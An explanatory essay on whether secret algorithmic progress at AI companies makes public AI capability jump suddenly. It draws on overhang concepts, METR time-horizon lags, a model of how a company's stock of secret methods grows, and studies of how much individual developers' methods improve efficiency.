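# Secret Algorithmic Progress and Sudden Jumps in AI Capability

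## What AI developers keep secret, and why that might make progress jump

Secret algorithmic progress means improvements in the methods or training data of AI systems that a developer knows about but outsiders do not. The leading AI companies published most of their methods in the mid-2010s and now publish far less. Some people who work on AI policy and safety think this makes the technology more dangerous because advances can accumulate in secret and then be released together, so that governments and the public face a sudden jump in what AI can do. Others think secrecy does more good than harm, since whatever a developer publishes also reaches its rivals, including careless ones. The dispute depends partly on how AI systems improve.

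### What goes into a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, like those behind ChatGPT. Building one takes computation, data and specialised labour, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written for governments. Developers first collect and clean an enormous stock of text, images and other material. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They can then offer the finished system to customers or keep it for their own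 work, which is known as internal deployment.

Know-how can improve each of these stages. Two companies with the same chips and the same web pages can end up with quite different models, because one filters its data better or has found a network design that learns faster. Gains that give the same capability with less computation, or more capability with the same computation, are called algorithmic progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to measure how much of this know-how is common to the whole field and how much belongs to a single company.

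Algorithmic progress is fast, but nobody knows its pace well. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, meaning that a given capability needs a tenth of the training computation a year later. The essay's 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and its author admits that the guess could easily change. Much of the gain may come from better data, which makes "algorithmic" a slightly misleading word. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty, because researchers need to know how much computation went into each model to estimate the pace, and often they don't.

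Researchers combine the two sources of growth into "effective compute", which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose that every year a developer doubles its training computation and, through secret methods, triples its efficiency. Its effective compute grows 2 × 3 = 6 times in one year and 36 times in two. An outsider who can count the chips but doesn't know the methods sees growth of only 4 times over those two years, so the remaining factor of 9 is hidden progress. The public sees two sixfold steps if the developer releases a model every year, or a single 36-fold step if it releases nothing until the end of the second year.

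Some methods save more computation at larger scale, so real gains do not multiply this neatly. The Epoch AI essay describes an experiment in which replacing an older network design with the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, cut the computation needed for a very small training run by a factor of 6.3. For a run thirty times larger, it cut the computation by a factor of 26.

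A developer can keep secret its methods (algorithms, code, training recipes), its capabilities (what its systems can do) or its plans, and it can disclose one without the others. For example, a company can publish a model's test scores without explaining how it trained the model, or describe a technique in a paper while keeping a stronger system secret. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) similarly distinguished technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines. Krakovna added that outsiders often struggle to reproduce a result from a published paper alone, since neural networks need a lot of tuning. Below, method disclosure means telling outsiders how a system works and how its makers built it, and capability disclosure means telling them what it can do.

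### From publishing to withholding

The change from openness to secrecy is best documented at OpenAI, because it began with a public promise to share its work. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that it would share any patents with the world. Such openness was less unusual then than it now sounds. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. In his account, companies allowed this less out of altruism than because the most talented young researchers wanted to build a reputation, and a company that forbade publishing would have had trouble hiring them.

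Doubts about the promise came within weeks. On 2 January 2016 (UPI, 2024), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to his co-founders Elon Musk and Greg Brockman that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". In the longer extract that Willison (2024) reproduces, Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise of AI to abilities far beyond human ones. If that happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, releasing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing the science was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short term and possibly the medium term. Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange after he sued the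 company.

OpenAI's public position on openness changed more slowly. An early mission page pledged that the organisation would not keep information private "for private benefit", though it expected to eventually need formal procedures for withholding technologies that raised safety concerns. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it still published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size or architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the dataset or the training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that the reason was primarily competition, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier pledge about private benefit. In an interview with The Verge that week, which Fortune quoted, he said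 of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong."

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces a decline in how much OpenAI publishes about its models, from the long research paper that accompanied GPT-3 to scattered launch posts, product pages and "system cards" (documents on a model's tests and safeguards) for the GPT-5 series. When a new model does better than the last one, outside researchers can no longer tell whether the cause is a better method, a bigger training budget, cleaner data or software around the model.

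Other companies have also become more secretive, though the measurement is rough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they tell the public about their flagship models. The average score out of 100 rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just over 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which had new criteria and included new companies in 2025, but part of it reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, reported how much computation it used for training in 2024 but withheld the figure in 2025.

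Training data and training computation were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Most companies published results from tests of their models' capabilities and risks, though often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. On this evidence, openness has declined more for methods than for capabilities, at least for released models. Scores for flagship products don't cover anything a company has built but not announced.

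### The argument in five premises

People usually state the worry about secrecy and sudden jumps in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Advances that developers do not publish accumulate inside their companies.
2. Outsiders cannot see these advances or infer them from what is public.
3. The advances reach the world all at once.
4. A sudden arrival leaves society worse prepared than a gradual one.
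5. Openness would keep progress visible and gradual, at an acceptable cost.

The claim about accumulation is that private improvements build on one another, and do so faster than they leak out or than others find them independently. The result would be one kind of overhang, a stock of potential that can turn into public effect quickly once something releases it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, describes how such a stock might grow very fast. A company puts an unreleased model to work on its own research, the research yields a better model, the better model takes over the work, and none of this requires a product launch. The primer starts from algorithmic progress of threefold a year and supposes that the model triples the rate, which it reckons as ninefold a year. (Three years of threefold gains packed into one would in fact make twenty-seven.)

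Outsiders plausibly cannot see the advances, because a better training recipe, unlike a data centre, does not show up on satellite photographs. But for the premise to hold, outsiders must also be unable to infer the advances indirectly, for example from the quality of released models or from staff who change jobs.

Progress inside a company can be smooth and still look like a jump from outside. Holding back a release or two is enough to create this effect. It can also happen when the company keeps its usual release schedule while its internal research speeds up, because each release is then a larger advance than the last. A leak or theft could have the same effect as a release.

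The remaining premises are about what is good for society, and they do not follow from the others. Somebody could be certain that public jumps are coming and still oppose openness because they think its drawbacks are too great. The fourth premise is based on the idea that laws, defences and institutions take time to build, and that people start building them when they see something coming. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, releasing stronger systems step by step, is based on much the same idea. The fifth premise contains several claims, since "openness" might mean publishing the methods or only reporting the capabilities, and the two may have different benefits and drawbacks.

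Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes nearly all of this argument in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), which uses AGI to mean an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expects the gap to widen for AGI, because company leaders will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown, and because automated research will require fewer people to know the secret. More than the surprise itself, he worries that a few dozen people would have to judge whether the new systems were trustworthy, with almost no outside scientists to correct them, and that a similarly small group could gain unprecedented power. He would keep the code and the trained model under guard, but he wants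 companies to report their internal capabilities, publish their safety reasoning for criticism and give thousands of outside researchers monitored access.

Bostrom also accepted part of the argument, that openness about capabilities would give people a clearer view of the future and so help societies prepare. In the same paper, while discussing who would gain influence from advanced AI, he made a remark that fits the third premise well. Computing power is fairly widely distributed, money can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent. But under closed development, access to algorithmic breakthroughs "might be more lumpy, stochastic, and local", meaning that they might come in large pieces, by chance, and in one place. He reasoned that a single company or small group is more likely to find a critical algorithm than to corner most of the world's computers. Such a breakthrough would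 take the public by surprise only if the group also kept it hidden.

### The case for secrecy

On methods, however, Bostrom's analysis leans toward secrecy. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computation and data separate them, and the race becomes closer. Suppose that making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after it is otherwise complete. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be ahead. In a tight race, a developer who stops to do it loses the lead to any close competitor who doesn't, and a larger field is more likely to include one. Safety measures that make a system slower or weaker create the same problem. A defender of secrecy can therefore grant that the public will be surprised, but argue that a surprise from one developer with time to spare is better than a race among many that the public can follow.

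Secrecy also slows the spread of dangerous abilities. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier. It acknowledges that they could catch up much more slowly if leading companies keep their innovations secret, though they would still catch up as long as some progress was shared. For people worried about misuse, that delay is the reason for secrecy. The essay from Epoch AI describes the fear that, soon after the best models can help novices develop biological weapons, cheaper methods could let novices train such models themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) attributes the current secrecy about algorithms to commercial interest, but suggests that governments and developers may have to restrict publication where the risk is high. It cites legal precedents such as the handling of classified information and the American Invention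 Secrecy Act.

When a developer announces what a system can do, even without saying how, rivals learn that it is possible and that a competitor has it, which gives them a target and a reason to spend. This is a reason to keep capabilities secret as well as methods, and Kokotajlo used to accept it. He believed that announcing milestones would make competitors race harder, and that one who cut corners on safety might then win. He has since concluded that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out whether or not the American public does. He cites the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

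## Overhang, discontinuity and surprise

Advances in AI can build up unseen and then appear all at once in several ways. A company may know a method that nobody else knows, or have a finished model it has not released. The technology may improve suddenly, or it may improve a little every week while outsiders see only occasional releases. Secrecy causes only some of these situations.

### Three kinds of overhang

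A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power that existing methods cannot turn into much capability. Suppose the world's data centres are full of chips but the best algorithms use them poorly. If someone then finds an algorithm that uses them well, capability rises as fast as people can train and run the new systems. This can happen without anyone hiding chips or algorithms, because nobody knew the better algorithm until it was found.

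*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reviews a version of this worry. Searching for a good design for an advanced system probably takes more computation than training one system of that design, and training takes more than running it. By the time the search succeeds, there should be enough hardware to run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts doubts that this would produce a leap by itself. The maker of a new audio player can also copy it onto a great many computers, but each copy replaces an audio player that was only slightly worse. The group is also sceptical that extra hardware could suddenly bring unusually large gains, because developers would probably have bought such a cheap improvement already.

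The audio-player reply depends on people already having the slightly worse version. If a company has kept its last three models to itself, outsiders don't have that version, so for them the new model replaces one from several versions ago. The change is sudden because the new model is easy to copy.

An overhang of unpublished methods is know-how that one developer has and others lack, such as a better way to filter data. It turns into capability when the developer uses it in a full-sized training run. Rivals can also learn it through a leak or an employee who changes jobs, and then apply it to chips they already own. Either way, the new capability usually appears only after weeks or months of training.

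An overhang of unreleased models leaves no such interval, because the company has already invented the methods and trained the models. It can release a model to customers in a day. A thief who copies the model's weights can run it immediately, given enough chips.

One kind of overhang can lead to another, since a company with plenty of chips and a secret method will soon have an unreleased model. But they call for different kinds of openness. Publishing methods reduces the stock of unpublished know-how. Reporting an unreleased model's test scores doesn't reduce the overhang, but it tells people about the model, so they have less reason to be surprised when it comes out.

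### Leaps in the technology and leaps in public view

A discontinuity is a step in a measured trend far above what the trend's past rate predicts. AI Impacts measures its size by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old pace. A public jump is a sudden rise in the best capability known to outsiders. Some hypothetical cases show how one can occur without the other.

Suppose the best score on some test of AI ability has been rising by two points a year. A company then discovers a new network design that raises its score by forty points within a week, equal to twenty years of progress at the previous rate, and it publishes everything immediately. This is both a discontinuity and a public jump. A rule requiring openness would not have made the jump more gradual, because the company had nothing to disclose beforehand.

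Suppose the score of a company's best model rises by two points every month, but the company releases nothing for eighteen months. Its next release scores 36 points higher than its last, which looks like a sudden jump to the public even though the company's engineers saw steady progress. The worry about secrecy applies well to this case, because the company could have made that progress visible by reporting the score each month, without revealing its methods.

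Secrecy can also hide a discontinuity. The company that made the forty-point discovery might have released the gain in ten instalments of four points, so that each new model gave customers a reason to upgrade. Outsiders would have noticed faster progress but no sudden jump.

Finally, suppose every company releases a model each month and publishes all its scores, but a government minister reads nothing about AI for three years. She then tries a chatbot and is astonished, even though capability did not jump either inside the companies or in the models they released. More disclosure would not have helped her, because she ignored what was already published.

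### How much a delay hides

The time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, can put rough numbers on the gap between a company and the public. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times most of its tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity by paying skilled professionals to do them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

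Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take a person, and models usually finish much faster. A model with a two-hour horizon may still fail at some two-hour tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

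In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose that capability inside a company doubles every *d* months and that the public always sees it *L* months late. The company's best system is then L/d doublings ahead of the best public one, a factor of 2^(L/d). With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a twelve-month lag is 12/3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or a factor of about 10. The estimate comes from public models, but horizons inside the company double at the same rate as long as the lag is constant.

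| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | about 100 |

METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months. The 1.8-month figure is a hypothetical that assumes the pace doubles again. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an earlier update to the figures, had already put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) made up a sizeable share of spending on computation. The November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

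Estimates of individual time horizons are very imprecise. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The formula needs only the doubling time, which is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while one plausible kind of error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 3.6-month doubling time were wrong by 10%, the gap for a twelve-month lag would be a factor of between 8 and 13.

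A tenfold increase in time horizon is hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so this matters less for today's horizons of many hours.

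A more serious objection is that time horizons describe tidy tasks whose answers a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If usefulness at real work doubles every seven months, for example, a year's lag hides a 3.3-fold improvement rather than a 10-fold one.

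### When a delay becomes a jump

If the public always sees a company's models a year late, it sees them improve at the same rate as the staff do. If time horizons inside the company double every 3.6 months, public horizons do too, but they are about a tenth as long at any given date. Even a gap this large produces no jump while the lag stays constant.

Public capability jumps when the lag suddenly shrinks. If a company with a twelve-month lag releases its newest model, or a thief posts it online, public capability rises tenfold in a day. If the lag falls from twelve months to six, public capability rises by a factor of about 3.2. The lag can also close gradually. A company that takes a year to bring it from twelve months to zero releases two years of progress in that year, so public capability doubles every 1.8 months. While a company releases nothing, its lag grows by a month every month,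 and outsiders see no progress from it.

Infrequent releases also produce jumps, and the size of those jumps doesn't depend on the lag. At the current pace, a company that releases a model every two months improves on its last public model by a factor of about 1.5 each time, whether the new model is fresh or a year old. A company that releases once a year improves by a factor of 10 each time. An outsider who wants to anticipate jumps therefore needs to know how often a company releases models, as well as how long it holds them back.

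Faster research inside the company widens the gap even if the company becomes no more secretive. Suppose internal horizons have been doubling every 7.2 months and the public lag is six months, so internal horizons are about 1.8 times as long as public ones. If the pace of research then doubles, the internal horizon grows by a factor of 3.2 over the next six months, but the public one grows by a factor of only 1.8, because the models released in that time date from the slower period. By the end of the six months the gap has widened to a factor of 3.2, and it stays there. In general, doubling the pace squares the gap. The public trend doesn't change during those six months, so a government that relies on it would not see the acceleration.

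There is evidence that research has sped up in this way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence for this.

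### Surprise among people who were watching

People who follow the public trend closely can still misjudge it. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra guessed higher to allow for the possibility that progress had recently sped up. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative.

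Some of that surprise may have been noise, since the confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The two task sets are not strictly comparable, but 27 hours is close to the January guess.

In 2025, by contrast, the surprise was that progress was not faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly strong arguments that a big expansion of reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Instead, horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, without any very large jumps.

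Both forecasters were extrapolating from public data, but secrecy probably contributed to Cotra's surprise. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks of Cotra's forecast, so Anthropic very likely had the model, or something close to it, when Cotra made the forecast. A published score for it would have corrected the guess sooner.

### How often technologies leap

If technologies often advance in sudden jumps for reasons other than secrecy, a jump in AI would not need secrecy to explain it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for such jumps in the history of technology. For each trend, the researchers chose a past rate of progress and compared new data points with what that rate predicted. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new invention raises it to 800. The 200-unit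 gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts called a discontinuity moderate if it amounted to ten to a hundred years of progress, and large if it amounted to more. It called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was regular enough that the new point clearly broke with it. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 contained at least one moderate or large discontinuity. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust. The first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons produced two of the largest discontinuities, with roughly 2,000 years of progress in message speed and 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, respectively.

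The jumps were smaller in the examples from AI. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was not a discontinuity of that size either, though the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

About a third of the trends contained a large, robust discontinuity, but the share among technologies in general is probably much lower, because the researchers picked trends that they thought likely to contain one. AI Impacts therefore offers its figures only as a loose upper bound. The figures also depend on judgements about the earlier trend. For example, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had itself been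 speeding up.

The choice of measure matters just as much. OpenAI recently published how well 13 of its models, before any post-training, predicted text from the company's own code. METR calculated that the prediction error had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Yet two broad indices of AI capability show no break at that point. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long stretch of output to work through a problem, an ability that raises scores on the indices but isn't captured by the prediction error. An outsider could therefore see a sharp change in the trend or none, depending on which numbers the company chose to publish.

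The historical study provides little evidence about secrecy. The researchers sorted their measures by type, such as physical quantities and product features, and did not compare secretive inventors with open ones. A string of small secret improvements would also look like one leap in their data if only the last became known. Some of the largest leaps happened in public. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of structures, and Parisians watched it go up for two years. The makers of the atomic bomb worked in secret, but publishing their designs would not have made the bomb less powerful.

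By this measure, delay alone produces only small discontinuities. If research has moved at a constant pace and a twelve-month lag closes overnight, the public gets one year of progress early, a tenth of the ten-year jump that AI Impacts would call moderate. If a company that had always released its newest model released nothing for a year while its research continued at the same pace, its next model would fall where the old trend predicted. For that model to be a ten-year discontinuity, the company would have to make eleven years of progress, at the old rate, in that one year.

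But counting the years of progress in a jump is a poor measure of its consequences when the trend is this steep. At the current pace, one year of progress takes models from doing a day's work to doing two weeks' work. A public jump of that size would fall far below the study's threshold but could still catch a government unprepared.

### Smooth inside companies, sudden outside them

Some people who expect AI to automate AI research think that progress will feel continuous to a company's staff and discontinuous to everyone else, even if the release schedule stays the same. With a release every six months, halving the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8 increases the step between public models from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 10. Companies may also become less eager to release their best models, since a model that speeds up research could be worth more to its owner when used for research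 than when sold as a product.

AI Impacts agrees that AI improving AI would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only slightly faster than the one before, though it could look like one to most people. It was sceptical that this would happen, since feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else, and it asked for a strong reason to think AI would be different. METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence that the loop has started, though they don't show how far it will go. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

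The main objection is that AI companies have commercial reasons to release their best models. They need enormous sums from investors, who care about users and revenue, and a company without a famous product finds it harder to hire. If it holds back its best model, customers may go to a competitor that doesn't. But these pressures only force a company to sell something at least as good as what its competitors sell, so it can earn its revenue from a weaker model and keep the strongest for itself.

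How much the leading company can hide depends on its rivals. If it is four months ahead of a competitor that releases everything at once, the best public model is at most four months behind the leader's. At the current pace, that limits the gap to a factor of about 2.2. The limit no longer holds if the leader pulls further ahead, or if its competitors also start to hold back their best models, for instance because they all fear the same regulators or thieves. Competition therefore protects the public from large jumps best when the race is close, but on Bostrom's analysis, a close race also makes it hardest for developers to stop for safety work.

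## Do unpublished methods pile up?

The first premise is that advances accumulate inside companies that don't publish them. How much methods accumulate depends on how many a company discovers each year and how long each stays secret.

### A stock that levels off

Suppose a laboratory finds *a* secrets a year and each stays secret for τ years on average. As the stock of secrets grows, more get out each year, until as many get out as the laboratory finds. The stock then stays at *a* × τ. This is Little's law from queueing theory. In the same way, if ten customers arrive at a shop every hour and each stays half an hour, the shop has five customers on average.

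Suppose, for illustration, that the laboratory makes 12 discoveries a year and each raises its effective compute by 10%. If each discovery stays secret for nine months, the stock settles at 12 × 0.75 = 9 secrets, which together multiply effective compute by 1.1⁹, or about 2.4. If each stays secret for two years, the stock settles at 24 secrets, which multiply effective compute by about 10.

| Average secrecy | 12 discoveries a year | 24 discoveries a year |
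|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 secrets, 1.3-fold | 6 secrets, 1.8-fold |
| 9 months | 9 secrets, 2.4-fold | 18 secrets, 5.6-fold |
| 24 months | 24 secrets, 10-fold | 48 secrets, 97-fold |

Doubling the pace of discovery squares the advantage, and so does doubling the period of secrecy. But the stock of secrets grows without limit only if secrets never get out or one of these two quantities keeps rising. Otherwise it levels off, though this can take years. Suppose a laboratory starts with no secrets, discovers one method a month, and keeps each secret for two years on average, with every secret equally likely to get out in any given month. It has about 15 secrets after two years and 21 after four. Someone watching during those years could easily think the stock would grow forever.

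The table shows the advantage over someone who knows only the published methods. A competitor with nine different secrets of equal value would not be behind. Once a company sells access to a model trained with a secret method, customers benefit from the method without knowing how it works. The public can then be surprised only by discoveries that no released model contains yet, and a laboratory that makes 12 discoveries a year and releases a model every two months makes about two between releases. A thorough leak, however, would give rivals all the secret methods, including those already used in released models.

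### How much developers differ

Outsiders can't count a company's secrets, but they can look for the effects. If a developer's models consistently score higher than their training computation would predict, the developer probably has better methods or better data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a study by three researchers at MIT, looked for this pattern in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The researchers compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, with this regression:

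logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training computation) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where raising a score by one point takes more computation. The coefficient of 0.79 means ten times as much computation would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. The period effect measures progress common to all developers. The developer effect measures how much better a company's models score than those of small developers, given the same computation and release period. The remainder is anything specific to one model, such as specialised training.

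The period effect was 0.69 higher for models released from July 2024 onwards than for those released before October 2023, which is equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5 times as much computation. Shared progress had therefore cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. By the same conversion, if the invented laboratory's secrets gave it the equivalent of a 2.4-fold advantage in computation, they would raise a score of 50% to about 57%.

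Developers differed by more than this. Some needed up to 61 times less computation than the small developers to reach the same score. The factor was about 60 for Microsoft and 2.3 for DeepSeek. But efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer. Even after allowing for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient with its computation as one at the 10th. A company with a good recipe evidently doesn't get equally good results from it every time, although some of this variation comes from models specialised for other things.

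Computation explained 80–90% of the performance of the most capable models. Its share rose from 77% for the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 88% for the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training computation grew about 5,000-fold between those two models, while OpenAI's advantage over Meta in the developer effect was worth a factor of only about 2.2. Proprietary know-how made more difference to small, cheap models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and company-specific methods contributed about as much to this as shared progress.

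Taken at face value, the study implies that a leading company owes its position mostly to its chips, but it is weaker evidence about secrets than its title suggests. A developer effect measures efficiency, whatever the source. DeepSeek publishes its methods and still has a developer effect, perhaps because its engineers are good at carrying them out. And if every leading company found the same trick and none published it, the regression would count the gain as shared progress. The regression also gives each company a single effect for the whole period, so it couldn't detect growth in a company's stock of secrets, which would end up in the remainder.

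The estimates are also least precise for some of the most secretive companies. OpenAI's developer effect corresponds to roughly a tenfold advantage over small developers, but, like those of Anthropic and xAI (and DeepSeek), it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For the secretive companies' largest models, the researchers had to rely on outside estimates of training computation. When they dropped those models, they still found that computation was the main driver of progress at the frontier.

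The results also depend on the choice of models and test. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the spread between models from the same developer was 186-fold. The data include only released models and end in March 2025. They also exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the researchers didn't know how much computation that work used. The method behind reasoning models was probably the industry's most valuable secret at the time. When the researchers added ten reasoning models as a check, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

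### One large secret or many small ones

The invented laboratory's discoveries are all the same size, which fits some of the history of algorithms. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that most improvements in fields such as chess programs, the factoring of large numbers and physics simulations were incremental, and that progress was fairly smooth from year to year. In language models, however, a few large advances seem to have mattered more than all the small ones together.

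Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out where the gains of 2012 to 2023 came from. They first replaced components of a small modern transformer with older versions and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements raised the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older LSTM design, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. If a laboratory's secrets overlapped to the same degree, the tenfold advantage from two years of secrecy would shrink to less than fivefold.

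The researchers then trained models of several sizes, in the experiment described earlier, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the computation of a large model in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla scaling laws, a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training data, added another factor of 3.7. Smaller changes brought the total to 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers measured shares on a logarithmic scale, where the two large advances account for 88% of the total.

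Google published the transformer in 2017, and its subsidiary DeepMind published the Chinchilla result in 2022. A reconstruction built from known methods can't reveal unknown ones, so the fact that both advances are public doesn't show that secrets hardly matter. An earlier estimate put the whole gain of those years at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data, errors in the extrapolation, or unpublished methods could account for it. The period also ended just as the leading companies stopped publishing, so a discovery as important as the transformer might well stay secret today.

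The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable connections in a network), and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extend to 100,000 times more computation than the researchers used. The study also barely covers training data, which may matter more than design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of seven public training recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold, and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. They suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because large models have room to learn from mediocre text too.

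Developers are particularly secretive about their data, and outsiders can't recover a company's mixture of sources by using its model. Yet the 12-fold gain came entirely from datasets that anyone can download. A company that had kept an excellent filtering method secret since 2019 would have little advantage left, because public methods have overtaken it. The stock of useful secret methods therefore shrinks as public methods improve, even if nothing leaks.

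If gains do grow with scale, a secret method most helps the developer with the most computation. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage grew by 63% every time computation grew 4.1-fold. At that rate, a company with ten times as much computation as its rival gets about 2.2 times the efficiency gain from the same advance. Even if both companies know the method, the gap in effective compute widens from 10-fold to 22-fold. If only the larger company knows it, the 10-fold gap is multiplied by that company's full efficiency gain.

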